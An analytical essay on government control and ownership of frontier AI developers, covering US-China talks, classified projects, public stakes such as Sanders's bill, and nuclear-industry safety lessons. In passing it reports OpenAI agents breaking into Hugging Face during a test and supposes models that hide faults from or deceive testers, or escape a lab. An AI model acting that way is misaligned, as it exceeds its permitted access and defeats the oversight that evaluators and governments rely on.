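Forethought concludes that centralising American AI development in a government project could either ease or worsen the race with China, though its best guess is that it would make the race worse. China might respond by centralising its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Even with a large lead, a government that had created the project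 to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

A government's oversight of AI can alarm its rival even without any merger. According to The Cairo Review, Washington and Beijing each tend to read the other's oversight as militarisation. Chinese analysts conclude from the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and from the presence of the company's engineers inside the National Security Agency, that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. They can also point to the former NSA director on OpenAI's board and to American executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons. American analysts conclude from the way Beijing steers its AI companies that it has effectively nationalised them. Yet the essay finds no evidence that China's AI laboratories are deeply involved in its military industry.

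If Beijing thinks American AI laboratories are part of the US military, it has reason to bring its own laboratories closer to the state. That confirms Washington's suspicions about Chinese laboratories and gives it a reason to tighten control in turn. Safety measures can also worsen this cycle. The more plausible it is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the stronger the case for keeping that model and the chips it needs away from China. China may then see the safety argument as an excuse to contain it.

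The essay doesn't name the Chinese analysts it refers to, so its account of what Beijing believes rests on its author's judgement. American officials state their priorities more openly. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official who believes that will be reluctant to use his power over AI firms to slow them down.

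On the other hand, only states can make treaties. Two governments that control their AI firms could agree on a limit and enforce it, which two groups of private companies could not do. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a US-led body for AI that might include China and would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, considers having countries build the most advanced AI together. If state control leads to agreements like these, it could end the race it might otherwise intensify. The talks between Washington and Beijing are the best available test of whether it will lead to them.

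### What the US-China dialogue has produced

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little had followed.

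At a meeting with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out the subject China probably cared about most, American controls on chip exports. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during their latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

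The formal announcement came on 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words the next day, but wrote "AI" wherever the Americans had "SI", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

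Bessent described larger hopes on 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such a misunderstanding is close to the problem the Cairo Review's essay describes. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

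After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should start without one. He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

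The Chinese version was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. When the interviewer asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. As of 20 November, the United States had not published its own account of the meeting, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

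Six months of talks have produced an agreement to set up an alert channel, a plan to compare testing methods, and a promise about military AI that the two sides describe differently. Press coverage of the Shenzhen summit doesn't show the channel in use or mention a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

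An alert channel would still be valuable. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war. But the channel would not slow either country down. The military promise, even as Bessent describes it, would do little to prevent a coup, because one general commanding a thousand drones would satisfy the condition that a human take part in the decision.

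So far both governments have been willing to talk about accidents while they compete for the lead. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China. A limit that required both countries to give something up, and that each could verify, would be strong evidence against the fear that state control merely shifts the race from companies to governments. If Beijing merged its laboratories or moved them into military work and cited American controls as the reason, that would strongly support the fear.

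### Secret weights and secret findings

A classified project gives up outside scrutiny to protect its weights. That might be worthwhile if classification reliably stopped theft, but it is unclear how much protection a single secret project would add.

Forethought gives reasons why a single AI project could be either more or less secure than several. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. A government could also supply or require strong security at several private companies, which would be willing to pay for it if the profits were large enough.

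Centralisation would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Fewer groups could break into a well-defended project, but China is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive than before. Stopping weaker thieves is still a benefit, because criminals with a stolen model could do great harm. But the weaker protection against China undermines the usual reason for a secret national project, which is to keep the technology from Beijing.

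Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding faults in the model, and it can also deter insiders from reporting them. A researcher who leaves a company over a safety problem may be sued for talking about it, but someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. Foreign governments can't tell whether a secret project is run carefully, so they may assume that it isn't. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a coup plot.

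However, companies keep secrets too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI chose both the investigators and the dates they could examine. A government project could give full access to cleared inspectors, similar to the civilian board and internal auditors that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. They might see much more than outsiders see now.

Inspectors of a classified AI project could do a good job, but the public couldn't check their findings, and the government would decide who got clearance. METR and Redwood Research published what they found, so other researchers could check their reasoning. Congress would have to require that a classified project's inspectors be allowed to report to someone outside the project.

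A government can avoid much of this problem by keeping weights secret while sharing findings. A thief needs the weights to copy a model, but gains much less from a report that the model deceived its testers, as long as the report leaves out instructions for repeating a dangerous result. Forethought similarly proposes that a single project be open about its capabilities and its analysis of risks.

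In 2026 the US government has been moving towards keeping its findings about AI secret. The voluntary testing channel in Trump's June order keeps its benchmarking classified, which the Cairo Review calls unwise as AI comes closer to improving itself. In the Fable 5 dispute, the government did not publish its evidence of a hole in the model's safeguards, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the restriction was justified. The Commerce Department posted a page announcing that more companies had joined its voluntary testing programme, but the page disappeared soon afterwards. Each decision may have had good reasons, but together they show how a government can learn more about AI without the public learning much.

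The objection to secrecy would look much weaker if classified testing led to published warnings and visible corrections, and much stronger if a serious fault that officials already knew about became public only through a leak or an accident.

### One project, one set of mistakes

If a country has only one AI project, nobody else at the frontier can catch its mistakes. Competing companies have reasons to examine one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Forethought calls this a race to the top, but doesn't claim to know whether it is stronger than the pressure to cut corners.

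A single project would lose these benefits, and it could also repeat its errors everywhere. Suppose its training method teaches models to hide their faults from testers. The models pass its tests, and the army, the banks and the power grid all install models with the same defect. If there were several developers, another company might have used a different method and noticed the defect.

But more projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, four projects carry a 34% risk that at least one of them will do so.

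Rivals could reduce that risk by catching one another's mistakes. To bring the combined risk from four projects back down to 10%, they would have to catch about 74% of the flaws that would otherwise have led to catastrophe. If all four made the same mistake, the risk would be 10% with one project or four, but the extra projects would offer no protection. The single project might also be less likely to fail because it had no domestic rivals to outrun, or more likely to fail because nobody was criticising its work.

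Based on these invented numbers, having several projects seems to go from helpful to dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. Projects can learn from one another's failures while mistakes are survivable, but once a single mistake could be fatal, each extra project is another chance to make it. Nobody is likely to know exactly when that point arrives.

Before then, the companies' record can show how much protection comes from having several separate projects. The protection is real if companies often find faults in one another's models that the developers missed, but small if they all miss the same faults, perhaps because they train their models in similar ways and hire from the same few places.

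Forethought considers arrangements between the two extremes. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as the best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several projects could continue, but a central body would have to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model. The second arrangement keeps rival teams but limits their chances to make a fatal mistake. It is a strong form of state control that requires no merger or government ownership.

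It also rejects the argument that centralisation is inevitable, so people might as well plan for it. Rising costs could reduce the number of projects but still leave more than one. If advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Governments will want close involvement for security reasons, but they can get it through defence contracts and partnerships.

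Overall, the paper concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The paper calls itself a rough research note and presents this conclusion as tentative. That conclusion would be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, regulation failed to stop private companies from racing, or China did not speed up in response.

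The case for a single AI project also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. The note puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who thought the danger was much greater could accept the note's whole analysis of power and still want one project, if merging projects made loss of control less likely. According to the note, a merger probably would not reduce that risk by much, and the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

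### Which of Thierer's objections concern safety

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, objects to government control on broader grounds. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that it would stifle innovation, invite political favouritism, weaken America against its competitors and threaten free speech. He mainly attacks government ownership, including partial stakes and profit-sharing deals, but also licensing and extensive reviews. He would accept broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

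Thierer's argument concerns innovation, not safety. Markets may well discover better products than officials would, and losing those products would matter. But slower progress could also leave more time to make AI safe. If Thierer is right that bureaucracy slows everything down, a government takeover would be a poor way to win a race, but there would also be less reason to fear that it would speed up dangerous AI. The competitiveness argument concerns safety only for people who think that how dangerous AI will be depends on who wins.

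Favouritism is more relevant. Thierer draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to confuse the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes. He decided that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that the government should abolish it. An AI regulator that depended on a few favoured developers might likewise be slow to admit that their models were dangerous.

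The airline example supports Thierer's case against letting officials choose winners in AI, but it doesn't show that they should stay out of safety regulation. By Kahn's time a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated air safety, and it continued to do so after Congress abolished the board that had managed competition between airlines.

In his most recent example, the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar rights over an AI company could also use them for political ends, perhaps by keeping a flawed model in service because an important agency or region depended on it. That would be a safety problem, but the steel case shows only that officials will put politics ahead of profit.

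The speech argument is mostly about content control. Thierer fears that officials with influence over AI companies would use it to shape their models' output, much as he accuses the head of the Federal Communications Commission of threatening broadcasters over their coverage. Such control could seriously harm a democracy without making a cyberattack or a biological weapon more likely. It could also make a coup easier, because a leader who controls what most people learn from AI faces less opposition. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who leads a free-speech organisation and warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

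Observers can test the safety part of Thierer's case by watching how a regulator treats the companies its government depends on. If the regulator delays a major defence supplier's model on the same evidence that would lead it to delay a newcomer's, it has probably avoided capture. If it repeatedly clears the supplier's models and holds back similar ones from smaller rivals, Thierer's warning will look justified.

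## Governments as owners, and the safety record of state-owned industry

Shareholders in an ordinary American company elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers. The directors choose the chief executive, whose staff decide whether a product is ready to release. A government that buys shares in an AI developer is therefore two steps away from the decision to release a model, unless its shares come with special rights.

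### What different shares buy

| Holding | What the government can do | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Collect dividends and sell the shares | None |
| Small voting stake, perhaps with a board seat | Vote on directors and mergers; question managers from inside | Can argue for a delay, but the other directors can outvote it |
| Half the votes or more | Elect half the board, or all of it | Can stop a release, and with a majority can order one, by replacing managers if necessary |
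| Golden share | Veto whatever decisions its terms list | Can stop a release if the list includes releases |
| Full ownership | Appoint and dismiss the whole board | Can stop or order any release |

A government with a single board seat gains more from the information than from the vote. Its director would see test results and incident reports that the public rarely sees. But directors owe loyalty to the company, so she couldn't freely pass those documents to a ministry or vote for an expensive delay just because the government wanted one. She would have somewhat more discretion at OpenAI or Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations and so let directors weigh the public interest against profit.

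Golden shares became common in Britain in the 1980s, when the government sold state companies but wanted to prevent foreign ownership of some of them. The best-known American one dates from 2025, when Washington made it a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. It carries no claim on profits, but it gives the government a veto over plant closures and some other decisions, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains. US Steel's charter gives that veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president.

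For AI safety, the list of decisions the government can veto would matter more than the share. A useful list might cover publishing a model's weights, releasing a model above some level of capability, and removing safeguards. The government could still veto only what the drafters had foreseen. A veto over releases would not have prevented the worst incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

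Private bodies can hold similar rights. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board. A government that owned ordinary shares in Anthropic might have far less influence over the company than the trust does, even with far more money invested.

Full ownership gives a government the most power, but it doesn't necessarily make clear who is responsible. The R Street Institute cites OECD reports that found state-owned enterprises suffer from "politically motivated ownership interference" that blurs who is responsible for what. If a minister pressed a state laboratory to release a model that then caused a disaster, the minister and the engineers who tested it could blame each other.

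### Intel's passive shareholder

The US government's largest stake in a technology company gives it almost no say in how the company is run. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion that Intel had expected to receive as grants. Intel announced that the government would be a passive owner with no board seat or special right to information.

The US government can't vote its Intel shares as it likes. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where a vote would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. The government's shares thus strengthen whoever already runs the company, and Intel warned investors that other shareholders would lose influence. The same clause at an AI developer would work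 against any shareholders who wanted a more cautious board.

One part of the deal could be adapted for safety. The government also received warrants, which let it buy more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. If Intel's shares are worth more than $20 then, selling the foundry would cost the other shareholders money.

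A developer could issue warrants that the government may use only if the company publishes the weights of a dangerous model or drops an agreed safeguard. If the company is worth $852 billion and the warrants cover 5% of its shares at half price, using them would transfer roughly $21 billion from the other shareholders to the government. That is a serious deterrent, and no official would have to approve each release. But it works only if someone can establish that the company broke the condition, so the government would still need inspectors.

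Intel's case also shows that shares may matter little to a government's influence over a company. President Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before the two men agreed the deal. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, the White House was also instrumental in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026. The government owned no part of Nvidia. Trump has since said he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported no decision to buy one.

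### The 5% offer from OpenAI

Public stakes in AI developers gained support quickly in June 2026. On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. In the reported remarks, he spoke of sharing the money with the public but not of testing or delaying models.

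On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration 5% of its shares. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. Under the plan, the other leading American developers would also give 5%, and the shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests Alaska's oil money. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal might need an act of Congress.

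It's unclear who raised the idea first. SAN presents the offer as unusual because OpenAI made it before the government asked. But Reuters columnist Mike Dolan cites an early June report that senior officials had already talked to AI executives, including Sam Altman, about giving up shares voluntarily. In late November, Mint still described the 5% stake as something Altman had discussed, and there was no report of a deal.

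A 5% stake would add almost nothing to the government's power over releases, which it has already used without owning any shares. When the Financial Times published its report, the government had just lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners.

OpenAI may gain more from the arrangement than the government does. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that a small public stake could give a company "political insurance" against harsh regulation, antitrust cases or a break-up. He supports public stakes if they are passive, and proposes that a separate fund hold them, with little or no voting power and no link to the ministries that regulate or buy AI.

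Kalash's design would protect the regulator from the owner's interests, but it would also give up any influence over safety that the shares might have given the government. He would instead attach safety conditions to public support. In return for public computing power or contracts, a company might have to support safety testing or place its safety documents in escrow, where the government could get them if the company failed.

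### Sanders's half

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government's shares in AI companies to give it control over them. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue pay a tax in newly issued stock. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, which would then own half the company. The bill covers chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as large models.

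Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and put as many representatives on each company's board as the shares allowed. Those directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of profit, which would remove the main legal obstacle for a government director who wants to delay a dangerous model. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter, making its influence more visible to outsiders than a phone call from the White House.

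Sanders intends this power to slow companies down. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the bill might not give the public that ability in the way he expects.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on company boards. With half the seats, the government's directors could block a proposal that came before the board, but managers normally decide on model releases without a board vote. The government's directors would first have to pass a rule reserving releases for the board, and they couldn't do that if the private directors all voted against it. If the board deadlocked, the chief executive would be free to carry on. The government might do better in an ordinary listed company,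 where half of all the shares could win every contested board seat because some private shareholders never vote.

The bill could also disrupt existing safeguards. It takes half of every class of equity, whatever the company's charter provides. At Anthropic, that would seem to include the stock that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors. The trust would then need the commission's agreement to elect anyone. This would be an improvement if the commission cared more about safety than the trust did, but not if it cared more about jobs or dividends.

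Another clause forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This is a sensible antitrust rule, but slowing every company at once would look a lot like coordination. If the clause works, it may therefore rule out the most valuable thing the commission could do for safety. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when every government director has the same goals.

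The commission would also need the companies to make money. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, describes an annual payout of 5%, or more than $1,000 for every American. On a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion a year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Many of them make no profit, as Sanders acknowledged. Voting to hold back a profitable model would therefore mean voting to reduce the payment to every American.

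A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says one commissioner will have expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. Someone who had spent a career selling AI models would therefore qualify after two years away from the industry.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). Roll Call said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but unpassed bills die when a Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could still veto it.

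### State money in India, the Gulf and Russia

India is a milder case. In 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian large language model and gave it subsidised computing power. Kalash, writing in July 2026, mentions reports that the government could take a small stake in return, though he describes this only as a possibility. A stake would give the government a share of the value that its subsidy helped to create, but Sarvam's dependence on the subsidised computing power probably gives the government more influence than the shares would.

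The Gulf states invest on a larger scale, and some of their companies are much closer to the ruler. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. In 2024, G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded MGX, an investment company that has since bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic AI models.

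Saudi Arabia's crown prince could presumably block the release of a Humain model on his own, since he heads the company, the fund that created it and the government. MGX's minority shares in American developers carry no comparable power over releases. But Abu Dhabi profits when those developers grow, and a developer that needs money has a reason to keep Abu Dhabi happy.

Russia owns half plus one share of Sber, the country's largest bank and one of its main AI developers. That stake gives the state enough votes to control the board, which the US government doesn't have at Intel and wouldn't have at OpenAI. Sber has nevertheless published the weights of some of its GigaChat models. Those models are well behind the best American ones, so publishing them may have done little harm. But it shows that state control of a developer doesn't by itself keep its models secure, because that depends on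 what the state wants from them.

### A regulator with something to lose

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies. In his view, it can't remain neutral if it also owns them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

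A government that owns shares in a technology firm can gain or lose billions of dollars. As Intel's share price rose, the US government's stake reached a value of as much as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper.

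A financial interest in companies doesn't necessarily stop a government from regulating them. The United States already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it has long had a bigger financial interest in most profitable companies than a 5% stake would give it, yet it still recalls cars and rejects drugs. But tax revenue comes from whichever company succeeds, while a stake in one developer gives the government a reason to prefer that developer to its rivals. Altman's plan would reduce this favouritism, because every leading developer would hand over the same share. It wouldn't help newcomers outside the fund, and it would make officials somewhat more reluctant to slow the whole industry.

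The stake would also be much more visible than tax revenue. A president can boast about a portfolio, and if his regulator announced a delay, any fall in the portfolio's value would make the news that day.

### Whether public operators have been safer

Few governments own serious AI developers, and none of those developers has a long safety record, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Three studies are especially relevant, though only one directly compares public and private owners.

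*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compares how well public and private facilities in the United States obey environmental law. It covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

The public facilities broke the rules more often than the private ones. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to be out of compliance with the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and were 29% more likely to break the rules on monitoring their water. When power plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act, regulators were also 20% less likely to fine the public ones, although they were only 1% less likely to punish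 them at all.

Konisky and Teodoro explain this by arguing that the usual penalties are less effective against governments. A private company pays a fine out of its profits, but a city pays with its taxpayers' money, and no regulator will close the only waterworks in town. A mayor who dislikes a rule can also complain to other politicians, who may listen more readily to her than to a company. And a public utility may struggle to pay for repairs, because the officials who would have to raise prices want to be re-elected.

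The study is observational, so public and private facilities may differ in ways the statistics don't capture, such as the age of their equipment or the poverty of their customers. The data also include only recorded violations. If inspectors overlook more violations at public facilities, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Most of the public owners were local governments under state or federal regulators, so the study may understate the problem when one national government is both owner and regulator.

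In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied worker deaths at publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries. They examined political influence rather than ownership, counting a company as connected if a senior executive had previously held a high government post. In their preferred analysis, workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at unconnected ones. The pattern also held within companies as their connections changed over time.

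Their other results suggest that connections helped companies avoid precautions before accidents rather than escape blame afterwards. Officials reported fewer major safety violations at connected companies in years without a fatal accident, but this difference disappeared in years with one. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to win promotion.

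Fisman and Wang's results don't prove that political connections cause worker deaths, because a company that expects trouble with inspectors may seek out connected executives. They also can't show that state-owned companies are more dangerous than private ones, because private companies can have connections too. But they give reason to worry about any AI developer that officials regard as one of their own, whoever owns it.

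Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is the study most likely to mislead people debating state ownership. Starting in 1999, utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Many people feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't, using records of fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

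Most of the sellers were already private companies. Before a sale, regulators set the prices a reactor's owner could charge. Afterwards, the owner sold electricity at market prices. Hausman's study therefore compares price-regulated companies with merchant ones and doesn't test state ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected both groups throughout. The buyers also tended to own many reactors, so experience may explain some of the improvement. No American reactor melted down in those years, so the study measures warning signs rather than catastrophes.

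Profit may not always compete with safety. A merchant owner earns nothing from a reactor that has shut down, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less to lose from a shutdown.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, is a better example of a government owning reactors. In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a serious fire at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In 1985 it shut down all its operating reactors over safety problems, and it needed approval from the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restart them. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened at a privately owned plant. Neither kind of owner was reliably safe, though both had to answer to a regulator they didn't control.

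### The Atomic Energy Commission and Chernobyl

That regulator was only four years old when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Before 1975 a single body, the Atomic Energy Commission, built America's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1954 law had given it both civilian jobs. In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the rest, but the same commissioners still ran both groups.

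The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and these jobs conflicted when it found evidence of danger. In the mid-1960s its experts found that a worst-case reactor accident could be much deadlier than its published estimate, but it didn't release their work until 1973. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model of a reactor core. When the commission held hearings on its cooling rules, some experts from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. A commission responsible only for safety would have had less to lose by publishing such findings.

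Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and gave weapons and research to another agency. Congress did this partly for safety and partly because the 1973 oil crisis had made the government eager to develop new energy sources faster. But in 1979, President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island concluded that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator.

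The Soviet state designed, built, operated and inspected its own reactors. In 1983 it created a separate committee to supervise nuclear safety, but the committee had little power over the ministries that ran the industry. That year, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed a dangerous flaw in the RBMK, the reactor type also used at Chernobyl. Inserting the control rods, which should reduce a reactor's power, could briefly increase it. The designers told other plants about the effect and proposed changes, but nobody made them in time. On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged.

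Soviet officials at first put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. In 1992 a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its earlier account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Its report, *INSAG-7*, criticised the safety culture of the Soviet designers and regulators as well as the plant's. The regulators lacked the independence to insist on repairs, and secrecy kept the operators from fully understanding the danger.

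State ownership made this failure easier, but the same conflict of interest can arise when the owner is private. A private company, TEPCO, ran the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The agency that inspected the plant belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. Japan moved nuclear safety to a new, independent regulator in 2012.

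### What carries over to AI

The danger of having one body both promote and inspect an industry applies almost unchanged to AI, and the US Commerce Department already does some of both. It holds the government's Intel shares, promotes American exports, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. If it took OpenAI shares as well, the testers would work for a department that lost money whenever they found a serious fault. Sanders's bill would put the shares in the Treasury, which is better, but a testing body outside both departments would be safer still.

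Every RBMK reactor had the same flaw, and the people who knew about it worked for the state that would have had to pay for the repairs. A government that owned its country's main AI developer could be in the same position if a fault turned up in a model that its army and tax office already used. It would have to pay to replace the model and admit that it had deployed a dangerous one. An independent regulator would need the power to suspend the model, since Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that fining the government would achieve little.

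Hausman's result applies only partly to AI. An AI company loses customers if its model keeps crashing or deletes their files, so it has a commercial reason to fix those faults. But when a model is unusually good at finding security holes in software, the same ability makes it both dangerous and valuable, so turning it off protects the public but costs the company sales.

Judging safety officials by the number of deaths seemed to help in China, but it would probably work badly for AI. Chinese provinces could use this measure because fatal accidents are common enough to count. Years without an AI catastrophe might mean that officials were doing well or had been lucky. If their promotions depended on having few incidents, they would also have a reason not to look for them. Rewarding testers for finding serious faults before release would make more sense.

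Regulators also have less time to correct mistakes with AI than with nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, and a regulator that finds a flaw can order the owner to shut it down, as long as it acts before an accident. Delay and leniency did harm in the nuclear industry, but a regulator could usually correct its mistake the next year. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so an inspector who needs a year to overcome a minister's objections will be examining an obsolete system. If the developer has published the weights, the regulator can no longer shut the model down.

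## Where a government's leverage over a developer comes from

A government can have leverage over a developer without owning shares in it. It can issue legal commands, control the chips, electricity and cloud computing that the developer needs, refuse to buy its products, affect its access to money, close a market to it, or put personal pressure on its executives and staff.

### What a government can order or withhold

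A legal command works fastest when an agency already has the power to give it. The US Commerce Department, for example, can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that it needs an export licence for a named product or activity. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Managers obey such orders because they could face fines or prison, and because banks and suppliers won't help them break the law. If no statute covers what officials want to do, they may stretch one written for something else. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that without a federal AI law, the US government must rely on "ad hoc legal contortions".

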